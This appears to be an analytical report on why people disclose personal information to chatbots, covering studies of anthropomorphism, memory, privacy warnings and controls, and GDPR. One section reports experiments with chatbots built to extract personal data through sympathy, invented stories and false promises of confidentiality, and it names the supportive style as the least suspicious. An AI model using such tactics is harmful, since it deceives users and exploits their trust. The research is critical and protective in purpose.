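People may tell machines things they hide from each other because a machine won't think less of them. Gratch, Lucas and colleagues tested this in *It's Only a Computer* (2014) with an animated on-screen interviewer that asked adults about things like how well they slept and responded with nods and sympathy. The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled the interviewer, and others that a person in another room was watching, listening and choosing what it said. In both groups, a person actually controlled the interviewer for some participants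 and software controlled it for the rest.

Participants who believed that only a computer was listening reported less fear of being judged than the others, with average scores of 16.5 and 18.6. They also did less to make themselves look good on a questionnaire. Neither measure differed detectably by whether a person or a computer was actually in control, so people apparently relaxed just as much when they wrongly believed that nobody was listening.

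The effect on fear is modest. Gratch and colleagues report an effect size of 0.75 standard deviations, but their averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. They also excluded more than a third of the 239 people they recruited, partly for misidentifying who had controlled the interviewer. These exclusions could have made the remaining groups less comparable. The study measured how people felt rather than what they said. According to USC Today, a companion paper led by Lucas that year found that people were more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing.

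Gratch and colleagues describe an older survey method that separates the fear of being judged now from the fear of being judged later. The interviewer asks a question, and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet and seals it in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way even though they know someone will eventually read the sheet. Chatbot users are in much the same position, since nobody reacts as they type but a reviewer or a court may read their words later.

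A chatbot's lack of judgement is some guide to the risk of confiding in it. Users of companion chatbots told Chiu and Foote that a friend might pass on a secret, whereas the chatbot had no connection to anyone they knew. They were right that it wouldn't spread their secrets among acquaintances, and several were more willing to seek support from it than from people around them.

Chiu and Foote distinguish this horizontal privacy, between the user and whoever she is talking to, from vertical privacy, between the user and the company. When she messages a friend, the friend and the company that carries the message are separate, so she can trust one without trusting the other. But everything she tells a chatbot also goes to the company. If the chatbot never judges her, that is good evidence about horizontal privacy but no evidence about how the company will treat what she says.

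### Exchanging confidences

People tend to confide in those who have confided in them. *Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) found that people were also more likely to reveal intimate information to a computer that had first revealed something about itself, and that the order of the questions mattered. According to the research review in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026), later experiments with chatbots had similar results, but the benefits depend on whether the chatbot's disclosures are relevant and seem appropriate.

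When two people exchange damaging secrets, each gains some protection because either can retaliate if the other talks. A chatbot has no reputation or job to lose, so its confidences give the user no such protection, and its provider can have it produce any number of them. Users therefore can't judge the risk of disclosing something by whether the chatbot has confided in them.

An agent's self-disclosure can also prompt people to disclose more without making them trust the agent. In a 2006 Korean experiment, Park, Lee and Yoon varied how much an on-screen agent disclosed and how intimate its disclosures were. Participants disclosed more when the agent did, and their disclosures were more intimate when the agent's were. But they liked and trusted the agent less when its disclosures were more intimate. Perhaps they felt obliged to reciprocate, as people sometimes do when a stranger confides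 in them.

In *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a robot told people about its supposed conversations with others. Some participants apparently did not regard this as real self-disclosure, and one felt that the robot was "trying to trick me into talking". This suspicion is reasonable when the robot's experiences are invented.

### Human-like design and trust

Reciprocity is one form of anthropomorphism, which means giving a machine human-like features or treating it as human. Other forms include a name, a face, a casual tone and apparent feelings. Several of Chiu and Foote's interviewees said a friendly, attentive manner lowered their guard, and one said it was easier to "overshare, especially by mistake". Another was more careful with ChatGPT, which felt like a "very intelligent box", than with a companion chatbot that seemed to have an identity. Chiu and Foote recruited partly through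 a Replika forum, so their interviewees probably like companion chatbots more than most users.

Even they did not treat the companion entirely as a friend. They tended to trust the chatbot but doubt the company, and many told it intimate things while withholding identifying details such as full names, photos and social security numbers. Four used fake names. These precautions were partly well calibrated to the risks. But one interviewee felt safe sharing any text because she thought it couldn't really be traced back to her, overlooking that her account and the text itself could identify her.

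Some interviewees also felt more comfortable with small companies, such as the one behind Replika, than with large technology firms, which seemed more intimidating. But size is a poor guide to risk, because a small company may have less use for a user's data but also less money for security, as some interviewees realised.

Experimental results on human-like design are less consistent. *Do We Talk to Robots Like Therapists, and Do They Respond Accordingly?* (2025) cites research in which people opened up more to warm, non-judgmental listeners. It also cites a comparison in which people chose much the same topics whether talking to a person, a humanoid robot or a voice without a body. A warm manner may therefore matter more than a human appearance.

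Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, varied how human-like a chatbot was and observed what 222 people disclosed to it. Human-like design could make the chatbot feel socially closer, but it could also trigger the "uncanny valley", the unease people feel when something is almost but not quite human. Making a chatbot more human-like can therefore lead users to disclose less.

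In the same paper, people with more privacy concern disclosed less, but this link was weaker when the information was sensitive. If worry really restrains people less when exposure could hurt them more, they are calibrating in the wrong direction. The weaker link could also be a statistical effect, because concern can make less difference if nearly everyone holds back on a sensitive question.

Zhang and Zhu also found that trusting the chatbot did not necessarily lead people to disclose more. In contrast, Niu and Mazhar (2026) found a role for trust in *Decoding user disclosure intentions in generative AI*, a survey of 1,034 users in China. Users who saw generative AI as more empathetic and autonomous said they were more willing to give it personal information, and trust accounted for part of the link.

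The survey measured what people said they would disclose, while the experiment measured what they did disclose. Someone who likes AI will tend to give high ratings to its empathy, its trustworthiness and their own willingness to disclose, so survey answers can be correlated even if trust has no effect on disclosure. In a real conversation, what the chatbot asks and what people need from it may matter more than trust. With 222 people, the experiment could also easily have missed a weak effect of trust.

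### Chatbots built to collect personal details

The most informative experiment on manner is by Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They built 12 chatbots by combining four conversational styles with three open models available in 2024, and randomly assigned each of 502 people to one chatbot. Three of the styles sought personal information. Participants could talk about anything, and thought the study was about their experience of the chatbot. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let people withdraw their data.

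| Style | What the chatbot did | Personal details obtained | How people felt about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chatted without any special aim | Fewest, with most people giving almost none | Low risk, trusted |
| Direct | Openly asked for details | Most, level with benefit-first | High risk, trusted less than the ordinary and supportive styles |
| Benefit-first | Helped with the request, then asked | Most, level with direct | High risk, trusted less than the ordinary style |
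| Supportive | Helped, sympathised, told stories about other people, promised confidentiality and asked | Fewer than direct and benefit-first, but more than ordinary | Less risky than direct and benefit-first, trusted as much as ordinary |

The three styles that sought information asked for it about equally often. More than 90% of the people who talked to them disclosed personal data, and over 80% answered every request. Among people who instead got a voluntary form before the chat, offered in exchange for a more personalised experience, only 24% disclosed anything and 6% answered everything. A form makes it obvious that someone is collecting data, and leaving a box empty is easier than ignoring a question in conversation.

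Zhan and colleagues call the supportive style the "clear winner", although the direct and benefit-first styles obtained more details. Their verdict makes sense for a collector who wants accurate information and doesn't want to arouse suspicion. People reported giving more false and incomplete details to the direct and benefit-first chatbots, and the totals include the false ones. The researchers checked some of these reports against the records of Prolific, where they had recruited participants, and 57 of the 61 people they could check had been honest about whether they lied. Of the 40 people confirmed to have given false details, 33 had talked to a direct or benefit-first chatbot, 4 to a supportive one and 3 to an ordinary one. The direct and benefit-first styles therefore had a smaller lead over the supportive style in true details than in total details, though nobody knows how much smaller.

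The false names are some of the better evidence that people respond to risk. A service that asks for more than the task requires probably has another use for the information, so an irrelevant question is a warning sign. One participant who wanted advice about changing jobs was willing to help, but objected that the chatbot should have asked about skills instead of a name and age. Another told a direct chatbot, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Participants expressed discomfort in 34% of conversations with the direct style and 19% of those with the benefit-first style.

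Nobody reported discomfort with the supportive style, even though the supportive chatbots had the same purpose as the others and asked questions about as often. People also found their questions as relevant and justified as the ordinary chatbot's. They were evidently responding more to how a chatbot asked than to how much information it was designed to collect. A provider can easily exploit this failure of calibration by changing a chatbot's manner while leaving its data collection the same.

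The supportive style combined several features, so the experiment cannot show which one worked. Participants' comments suggest sympathy mattered more than the stories, which a few people found inauthentic or unnecessary. Sympathy is not evidence of careful data practices, though it may have value in itself to someone seeking comfort. Follow-up questions are more informative, because their relevance helps indicate whether the details would improve the answer or somebody just wants the data.

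A promise of confidentiality is evidence about risk only to the extent that breaking it has consequences. A company that breaks a promise in its privacy policy may face regulators and lawsuits, but a chatbot can promise confidentiality whatever the policy allows. In this experiment, the promise came from chatbots built to collect data. Users would do better to ignore a chatbot's promise and look for the written policy.

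The experiment may overstate or understate what would happen elsewhere. The most common disclosures were age, hobbies and country, which are rarely dangerous, and people had already given Prolific some of these details. Paid participants may also feel obliged to answer. But the largest of the three models obtained the most information. People noticed that it asked for too much, partly because it asked several questions at once, but they didn't consider it riskier or less trustworthy than the smaller ones. Today's models are far better at conversation, so they could presumably put people even more at ease.

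In a smaller experiment with similar results, *Power of Words* (November 2025), Zhang, Bai and colleagues had 84 people talk to chatbots secretly designed to elicit private information. The chatbots obtained a specific kind of information about three times as often when they used communication strategies. Participants did not notice the manipulation, and rated the manipulative chatbots as more empathetic and trustworthy. Users who rely on their impression of a chatbot may therefore trust a manipulative one more.

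### How often do ordinary assistants ask?

These experiments show what chatbots designed to collect data can do, not what ChatGPT or Claude usually does. The closest evidence on usual behavior comes from Zhan and colleagues' experiment, where the ordinary chatbots rarely asked for personal data in 85% of their conversations. But these were open models without the memory, instructions and further training that companies add to their products.

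Audits of commercial services have mostly looked at the software behind the conversation, tracing where information goes after the user types it rather than counting how often an assistant asks for it. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) examines the network traffic of the 20 most popular chatbots. It also describes earlier audits of third-party ChatGPT add-ons, which found that some of those add-ons collected data that OpenAI prohibits them from collecting.

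Such a count would be fairly simple to make. Researchers could send each assistant the same few hundred requests, record every personal question it asks, and check whether answering those questions improves the advice. Without the last step, they couldn't tell whether an assistant that asks many questions is nosy or just thorough, since a good doctor would also ask the bus driver what she does for a living.

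### Memory and habit

A chatbot's memory, unlike its warmth, is evidence about risk. If a chatbot mentions last week's conversation, the service has kept at least some of it, and that risk is a reason to disclose less. But memory also makes answers more useful, so it can be reasonable to disclose more to a chatbot that remembers.

*Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), tested the effect of a chatbot's memory. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. In one group, the chatbot received summaries of the person's earlier conversations. In another, it received a profile based on a survey the person had filled in, and in a control group it received neither.

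People in all three groups reported similarly deep and intimate conversations. But the number of disclosures the researchers counted in the messages rose faster in the memory group. By the last day, the estimates imply an average of about 3.8 disclosures with memory and 3.4 in the control group. So people may have revealed more, without noticing, to the chatbot with memory. The evidence is weak, because the researchers did not correct this result for their many comparisons, and the difference averaged over all five days just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). More disclosures also aren't necessarily more intimate ones, since people may simply mention more small facts about their sister to a chatbot that already knows her name.

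The clearer result is that participants in every group disclosed more as the week went on, although the evidence that caution fades within a single long chat is poor. They also came to find it more acceptable to share intimate information with AI. Part of the rise in disclosure could come from the topics, if everyone discussed them in the same order and the later ones were more personal.

As participants got used to the chatbot, they found it more useful, which is a good reason to tell it more. But people who relax because a week has passed without trouble have little evidence that they are safe, since the harm from a leak or a lawsuit may come years later.

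A chatbot can also appear to forget what users tell it. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) compares a chatbot presented as a stranger with one presented as a familiar acquaintance. Users found the stranger more anonymous and less judgmental, while the acquaintance sometimes felt intrusive unless it had first built rapport by talking about facts. Users may therefore open up to a chatbot that seems to remember nothing, but their risk is lower only if the company actually deletes the conversation.

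Some of Chiu and Foote's interviewees worried more that the company might lose their conversations than that it might learn too much, because the shared history made the companion valuable to them. Users who feel this way have little reason to delete anything, so more of their secrets remain on the server.

What a user has already said can also change how the chatbot treats them. Kwok and colleagues gave models the same message after different conversation histories, with another model playing the user. The replies varied with how much the user had disclosed earlier, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of things. Most of these differences were smaller but still detectable several turns after the user returned to small talk. For several behaviours, models also differed most consistently from human supporters when users stepped back from disclosing, so a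 chatbot may not adjust as a person would when someone becomes more guarded. Because the users were simulated, the experiment cannot show whether these differences make real people reveal more.

### When is more openness a good thing?

Designers can reply that people often reveal too little. Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues (2017), in *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms*, call stigma a common barrier to psychiatric care and see virtual interviewers that build rapport as a way to overcome it. Gratch and colleagues give the example of a cancer patient who hides side effects for fear that her doctor will reduce the radiation. If shame keeps a patient from mentioning something her treatment depends on, a machine that removes the shame brings her closer to disclosing the right amount.

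This argument is strong for medical interviews, where someone will act on the answers and usually owes the patient confidentiality. It is weaker for consumer chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed an AI's personal advice without any benefit to their wellbeing. In another study they cite, giving a chatbot access to earlier conversations had no effect on social and emotional health. Average results like these could hide larger benefits for people who have nobody else to tell. Disclosure can also have benefits besides wellbeing, such as a correct warning about a drug.

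Opening up to a chatbot might also make people less open with each other. After five days, participants in Akbulut and colleagues' control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the change may have come from spending the week thinking about difficult relationships rather than from the chatbot. The group whose chatbot used the survey profile did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts, which suggests that the chatbot's design matters.

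Even where more openness is better on average, a chatbot's warm manner doesn't make people more open only with the safer services. Suppose the bus driver is too embarrassed to ask about her blackouts until a friendly chatbot puts her at ease. The answer is worth 40 dollars to her, so by asking she gains 30 dollars at Service A, where the expected harm is 10, but loses 60 at Service B, where it is 100. Both companies have reason to make their chatbots friendly, and Service B may have a stronger reason if it earns money from what she says.

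## Can warnings and controls bring disclosure closer to the risk?

Unlike a friendly manner, a warning makes people say less. But if every service shows the same warning, the bus driver will be equally careful with Service A and the much riskier Service B, so she will disclose less without being any better calibrated.

We can use her two services to calculate what the difference is worth. Suppose again that the value of an answer is spread evenly among users from 0 to 200 dollars, and that the expected harm from asking is 10 dollars at A and 100 at B. Without a warning, users assume that both services are as safe as A. With a general warning, they expect 55 dollars of harm from either one, and with an accurate label, they know the true figure for each. The averages in the table include people who don't ask, whose gain is zero.

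| | Ask Service A | Ask Service B | Average gain at A | Average gain at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 95% | 95% | 90 dollars | 5 dollars |
| Same warning on both | 72.5% | 72.5% | 85 dollars | 20 dollars |
| Accurate label on each | 95% | 50% | 90 dollars | 25 dollars |

The general warning costs the average Service A user about 5 dollars and saves the average Service B user about 15, so it does more good than harm only if more than a quarter of users use Service B. The accurate label does at least as well as the general warning at both services.

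A drop in disclosure doesn't by itself show that a warning has helped, unless users left out only details that would have added nothing to the answer.

### Notices before a chat

People who see a notice before a chat can still choose another service, but they may have forgotten the notice by the time they type something risky. In the Smart-Scan experiment, giving people more detail about the risks had no clear effect on their willingness to use the app.

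Warnings about other chatbot risks had mixed results in two experiments. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a notice that a chatbot was meant to persuade people made it less persuasive. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), people talked about a personal dispute to a chatbot that tended to flatter and agree with them, while a warning stayed on the screen. The warning changed how they saw the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. A privacy banner could likewise convince people that a service is risky without changing what they type.

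### Which controls do people value?

Settings let people act on a risk. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, identified nine kinds of privacy and security control in an audit of 87 chatbot apps. They then surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least once a month. Each person read descriptions of four of the controls and rated how each would change their willingness to use a chatbot, how protected they felt, and how much they expected it to help.

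The table gives odds ratios comparing six of the controls with the ability to delete a conversation. A ratio below 1 means people tended to rate the control lower than deletion.

| Control | Willingness to use | Feeling protected | Expected help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the account and all data | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Chat without saving it to the history | No clear difference | 0.62 | No clear difference |
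| Extra identity check at login | 0.40 | No clear difference | 0.57 |
| Turn memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 | No clear difference |
| Training opt-out | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Run the model on the user's device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

Kwesi and colleagues' analysis shows only that the lower-rated controls made people less willing to use a chatbot than deletion did. They write that these controls reduced willingness, but running the model locally may still have made people more willing than having no control at all.

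These ratings nearly reverse how well the controls protect users from the provider. Deletion works only after the company has received the conversation, whereas a locally run model need not send it to the company at all. Misunderstanding explains part of this. Some participants thought local processing meant continuing a chat on another device, and others thought it made the chatbot faster. Some who did understand it expected a less capable chatbot. That is a fair reason to be less willing to use one, but not to feel less protected. Also, only 4% of those who rated local processing had used it in emotional conversations, compared with 46% for deletion.

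For some users, however, deletion is the better protection. Several participants feared a partner or relative opening the app more than they feared the company, and a locally run chatbot may leave the whole conversation on the device for a "snoopy spouse" to find.

The training opt-out made people feel least protected, partly because they learned from it about a use of their data that many hadn't considered. A control can therefore also act as a warning. A company that offers the opt-out may look more dangerous than one that trains on every conversation and never mentions it, and users who react to that impression will move towards the riskier service.

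About a third of participants (116) said controls, especially deletion, would help them be more honest with a chatbot. About as many (121) doubted the controls would work as promised, and 40 said both. The first group's answers fit the earlier finding that people reveal more when they feel in control. Whether this is good calibration depends on what the control prevents. If the bus driver describes her blackouts because she can delete the chat tomorrow, deleting it makes her safer from a breach next year, but a reviewer could still read it today and a court could order the company to keep it.

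Kwesi and colleagues also point out that people who don't understand or trust a good control may make the opposite mistake and tell a safe service too little. Their scenarios were hypothetical, so the study cannot show how often people make either mistake.

### Warnings while people type

A warning that appears when someone presses send lets them change the message before it is sent. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, by Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, tested such a warning with ten computer science students at a US university. The students used an imitation of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails, sorting customer complaints and searching a housing contract. The researchers put invented personal details in these documents and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy.

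Students used the ordinary chatbot in the first session. In the second, one to four days later, a panel appeared whenever they tried to send a name, email address, phone number, physical address, date of birth or social security number. They could send the message unchanged or replace any of these details with a label, a fake value or, for some types, a less specific version.

In the first session, eight students showed no sign of thinking about privacy. In the second, three masked everything the panel flagged, five masked some of it, and two sent the flagged details unchanged. Four also began to leave out some details before pressing send. By design, the panel did not flag health or financial details, and only one student looked for details it had missed.

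Some students reasoned roughly as the privacy calculus describes. One shortened addresses instead of removing them, because the chatbot might need them to estimate travel times. Others masked details without judging the risk. One student was happy to share names but masked them because the panel made it easy, and another decided that addresses and birth dates must be important because the panel had flagged them. Both disclosed less, but presumably would have done so on a perfectly safe service too.

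Another student turned off training and memory, then stopped masking anything because he trusted the company's promise not to train on his data. But that promise doesn't stop the company from storing his messages or letting staff read them, so masking would have protected him from more than the settings did.

Every student used the ordinary chatbot first and the panel second, and no randomly assigned group used the ordinary chatbot twice. Some of the change could therefore come from practice or from guessing the study's purpose. Half the students did the two sets of tasks in the opposite order, so easier documents probably don't explain the result. The panel probably caused most of the masking, since nobody had masked anything without it, but ten students are too few to estimate the size of the effect among ordinary users. The chatbot's data practices also never changed, so the study can't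 show whether the panel improved calibration.

*Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, a second paper on what appear to be the same students and sessions, reports what they remembered at least a week later. Before the study, three of the ten students had mentioned masking individual details as a way to protect information, and afterwards all ten did. Their views on what counts as sensitive and why it matters changed little, which is unsurprising because only two had opened the panel's explanations and only one had read any. The researchers didn't check whether the students used masking in their own chats.

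### Warning fatigue and false reassurance

Two of the ten students found it tedious or annoying that the panel kept appearing, particularly when it flagged things they didn't consider private. Three initially thought the panel had already masked whatever it flagged, a mistake that could lead someone to send a social security number thinking it was hidden.

A longer study shows that people can easily notice warnings without acting on them. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) had 45 frequent users install a browser tool that checked their conversations with ChatGPT or Claude for 14 kinds of problem, such as invented facts, flattery and mishandled private information. The tool hid its warnings in the first week and showed them in the second, when it flagged 44% of the chatbots' responses.

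Nearly everyone (44 of 45) said the tool had made them more aware of possible harms. But the share of flagged responses that people questioned or checked rose only from 8.7% to 10.8%, which was not a statistically significant change. Privacy warnings were also among the less popular types. People rated 8 of 18 (44%) as helpful, compared with about 80% of the warnings about overconfident answers.

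The tool also reassured some users. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". On average, participants were less worried about privacy risks after the second week than after the first (2.7 versus 3.2 on a 1-to-5 scale), although this could be chance given how many comparisons the researchers made. False reassurance could be worse with private details than with wrong answers. If a detector flags the bus driver's name but misses her town and occupation, she may remove the name and send the rest more confidently than she would have without a warning.

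The tool also created a new privacy risk. By default it sent ChatGPT conversations to a model made by Anthropic, and Claude conversations to one made by OpenAI, so a second AI company received them. It warned users only after the chatbot had answered, when their messages were already on the provider's server. The students' panel avoided both problems by checking messages in the browser before they were sent.

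Even a detector that runs locally can remove the obvious details but leave most of the risk. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) warns that people often overestimate such filtering, because attackers can frequently use the remaining clues to work out what was removed. For example, one comment that Wang and colleagues used mentions the ghost of an executed monarch in Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT changed the building to "a famous palace", but a model could still infer that the writer was in Munich.

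Removing sensitive information is even harder in long documents. *Privasis* (2026) found that even the leading models of early 2026 struggled to do it, though today's may well do better. It addresses the problem by training smaller models that can run on the user's device, using examples made by splitting records into manageable pieces.

### Editing a conversation afterwards

Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, provide the best experimental evidence that a privacy tool can change what people disclose. They had a chatbot interview 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews, a topic that people can find awkward because it includes hidden use. The chatbot also asked about their education and current job, which drew out names, schools and employers. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups:

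- 66 people submitted the conversation as it was.
- 62 could freely edit it before submitting it.
- 60 could also edit it, but an AI first highlighted possible PII and offered to replace each detail with a placeholder or something more general, such as "young adult" for "18 years old".

| | No editing | Free editing | AI-aided editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII per message in the final version | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.107 |
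| Overall change in PII from editing | None | Up 2.6% | Down 41.2% |
| People who reduced their PII | None | 22.6% | 71.2% |

The AI's suggestions removed 41.2% of the PII, but the final figures make them look slightly more effective than that because the AI-aided group had disclosed less before editing. Working backwards from the reduction gives about 0.18 details per message for that group before editing, compared with about 0.25 for the other two. The difference could be chance, or people may have been more careful during the interview because they knew that an AI would check it.

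Free editing, by contrast, hardly reduced PII. People mostly used it to correct typing errors or expand on an answer, and about 12% of their edits added PII. This is only weak evidence that free editing increases disclosure, because the researchers' classification lists just 24 edited messages in the whole group. A safer conclusion is that people rarely remove identifying details just because they are able to edit their messages.

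The two editing groups nonetheless felt about equally in control of their privacy, with average ratings of 3.9 for free editing and 4.1 for AI-aided editing on a five-point scale. The researchers didn't ask the group that couldn't edit. Comfort with sharing personal information didn't differ significantly among the three groups either. So people's sense of control was a poor guide to how much identifying information they had left in.

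Li and colleagues think the suggestions worked by making people aware of risky details and by making those details easy to remove. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the AI both highlighted a detail and offered to change it with one click. Adding a group that saw only the highlights would show how much of the effect came from awareness. If most of it came from convenience, the people who accepted suggestions may not have thought any more about risk than the student who masked names because it was easy.

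Nevertheless, the edits probably brought disclosure closer to the right level. Researchers studying how people use AI to find work rarely need the name of someone's school district, so removing it lowers the risk and leaves the answer almost as useful. The AI-aided group made most of its edits to answers about education and work history, where the identifying details were. The edited answers were not significantly less relevant, clear or specific, although a language model did the scoring. However, the people who had disclosed the most removed the smallest share. The quarter with the most PII cut it by 36% on average and the quarter with the least by 62%, so the most exposed people were still the most exposed afterwards.

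The same suggestions could do more harm in a medical conversation. The tool looked for health information and affiliations as well as names, and a chatbot can't give the bus driver good advice if she removes her symptoms and her job. A useful tool would have to identify which details are needed to answer the particular question, as well as which could identify someone.

Timing is another obstacle. Li and colleagues could let people edit after the interview because the researchers had not yet received the final version, although OpenAI's models had already processed the original text. An ordinary chatbot has to receive a message to answer it, so the provider has the details before the user can reconsider. Editing the chat afterwards could still reduce later exposure if the company promptly deleted the original, but it can't undo anything that has already happened to the message.

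### An experiment that would separate the two outcomes

Researchers could test whether a notice improves calibration by running two versions of one chatbot that give equally good answers but differ greatly in risk. One version would delete each conversation within an hour and let nobody read it. The other would keep it for a year under the participant's name and let several reviewers read it. The practices would have to be real, and participants would have to agree in advance to use either version. The researchers would randomly assign each person one version and either no notice, a general privacy warning, or an accurate description of how that version handles conversations. Participants would ask their own questions about health or money.

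Let $S$ be the average number of personal details people tell the safer version and $R$ the number they tell the riskier one, with the subscript 0 for no notice and 1 for a notice. Then

$$\text{reduction} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(S_0 - S_1) + (R_0 - R_1)\right]$$

$$\text{calibration gain} = (S_1 - R_1) - (S_0 - R_0)$$

Suppose people who see no notice reveal six details to each version. If the general warning lowers this to four for both, the reduction is two and the calibration gain is zero. If people who read the accurate description reveal seven details to the safer version and three to the riskier one, the average reduction is only one, but the calibration gain is four. A study that measured only the reduction would favor the general warning, even though the accurate description did more to match disclosure to risk.

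People might respond to the risk by leaving out the facts they most needed to mention, so counting details isn't enough. Judges who don't know which notice each person saw should also rate how useful the answers were and identify which details those answers required. A warning that makes the safer version's answers worse does some harm, even if it also protects people using the riskier version.

The researchers would also have to check that people had taken in the notice. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 79% of those who saw the notice about persuasion later remembered it, but 29.5% of people who had seen no label reported seeing one that identified the chatbot as AI. Asking people what the notice said would therefore be a better check than asking whether they saw one. The experiment would also need to be large because, with groups of equal size, detecting a calibration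 gain takes four times as many people as detecting a reduction of the same size.

To test for warning fatigue, the study could run for several weeks and move some people to the riskier version halfway through, with a new notice explaining the change. Others would get an equally prominent notice that nothing had changed. If both groups disclosed less, they would be reacting to the notice itself rather than its content.

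## What should developers be required to do?

An accurate notice helps only people who can work out what it means for them. If users can do that, the law may need to do little more than require companies to be honest and let people refuse. Otherwise, protection has to come from safer default settings or limits on what companies may do with conversations.

### Choice or protection?

The best argument for leaving the decision to users is that only they know what an answer is worth to them. They also disagree about what companies should do with the same data. Christakis's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* cites a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of over 2,000 US adults, in which 45% said chatbot companies should never store health information. A law banning such storage would overrule many of the others, some of whom want a chatbot that remembers their allergies.

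Strict rules could also make services worse. A company that faces heavy liability for holding health data may stop its chatbot from discussing health at all, which would most hurt people who can't afford a therapist. Training on real conversations presumably improves the model for everyone, including those who opt out. And a company that can't read conversations will find it harder to notice that someone is planning an attack.

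But the argument from disagreement doesn't apply to every practice. In the same survey, only 5% accepted the sale or sharing of health information for purposes such as targeted advertising. Banning the practice would overrule very few people, whereas an opt-out setting would leave everyone else to turn it off themselves.

One argument for requiring developers to protect users is that privacy notices achieve little. King and colleagues point out that reading the privacy policies people encounter would take hundreds of hours, and that OpenAI alone relied on at least six separate documents. A user who read all of them still wouldn't know how likely a leak is.

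In the earlier example of Services A and B, the average user gained 25 dollars from Service B when it had an accurate label, because half of users stayed away and the rest accepted an expected harm of 100 dollars. If a rule instead cut B's expected harm to 10 dollars, the average gain would be 90 dollars, and nobody would have to read a label. Even if the rule made B's answers worse, they would have to lose about two thirds of their value before users were better off with the label.

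That result depends heavily on the invented 100 dollars. If B's expected harm were only 12 dollars, cutting it to 10 would be worth about 2 dollars to the average user, and a 2% drop in the value of the answers would cancel the gain. Nobody knows the real figures, so strict limits are easiest to defend for practices that could do serious damage and give users little in return.

A protective default is milder than a ban, because people can change it. In the UK survey, few chatbot users had opted out of training, and most had little concern about it. If training is off by default, users who don't mind either way lose almost nothing, and those who do mind but never find the setting are protected. The burden falls mostly on the company, and on later users if the model turns out worse.

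### What European law requires

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), already requires more than notice and choice. Companies must process personal data fairly, for specified purposes, and only as far as necessary for those purposes, a limit known as data minimisation. A company that wants to reuse data for a new purpose without consent must generally consider how closely the two purposes are linked, its relationship with the people whose data it collected, and whether the data are sensitive. Chatbot companies can argue that training is not a new purpose because they stated it from the beginning.

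They also need a legal basis. According to Ashurst's *EDPB ChatGPT Taskforce Report*, OpenAI relies on its "legitimate interests" to use what people type and upload. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, sets out the test for this in EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026):

1. The company or someone else must have a legitimate interest, such as improving a product.
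2. The company must need the personal data to pursue it.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not take precedence.

These guidelines are a consultation draft about data from websites, but the test also applies to chats. Companies may find it harder than it looks to show that they need the data. The EDPB suggests filtering out certain kinds of data and replacing real data with synthetic data where feasible. If a company could train nearly as well on filtered conversations, it would struggle to argue that it needs the bus driver's original message.

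Health data have stronger protection, because a legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions to Article 9's ban on processing them. In 2026 the EDPB emphasised that there is no general exemption from Article 9, according to news republished by Europrivacy, a certification scheme. The European Commission had proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, including some that would make it easier to develop AI with personal data. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks the proposed changes in the regulation's text.

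Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to build data protection into their products and, by default, to process only the data needed for each purpose. Under the text reproduced in GDPR.eu's *Art. 25 GDPR Data protection by design and by default*, companies must consider the state of the art, the cost and the risks to people. They can therefore argue that a protection is too expensive, but the standard rises as technology improves. Apple and Meta already process some AI requests on hardware designed to stop them from reading the content, so a rival can no longer argue that this is impossible, though it can still argue that it costs too much.

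Ireland's Data Protection Commission is the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process in which supervision staff discuss products with companies before launch, so that the companies can fix serious risks early. The Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated 4 December, describes one result of such talks. Several companies had planned to train models on emails and direct messages that AI agents could reach through users' accounts. The Commission told them this would breach the GDPR, and they committed not to.

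This protected users without requiring them to change a setting. It also protected the people who write to them, who had no such setting. The statement reminds people that they can opt out and doesn't call training on ordinary chatbot conversations unlawful, which suggests that the regulator accepts at least some training by default. But it does say that companies may not train on health and other sensitive data unless they fully comply with the GDPR.

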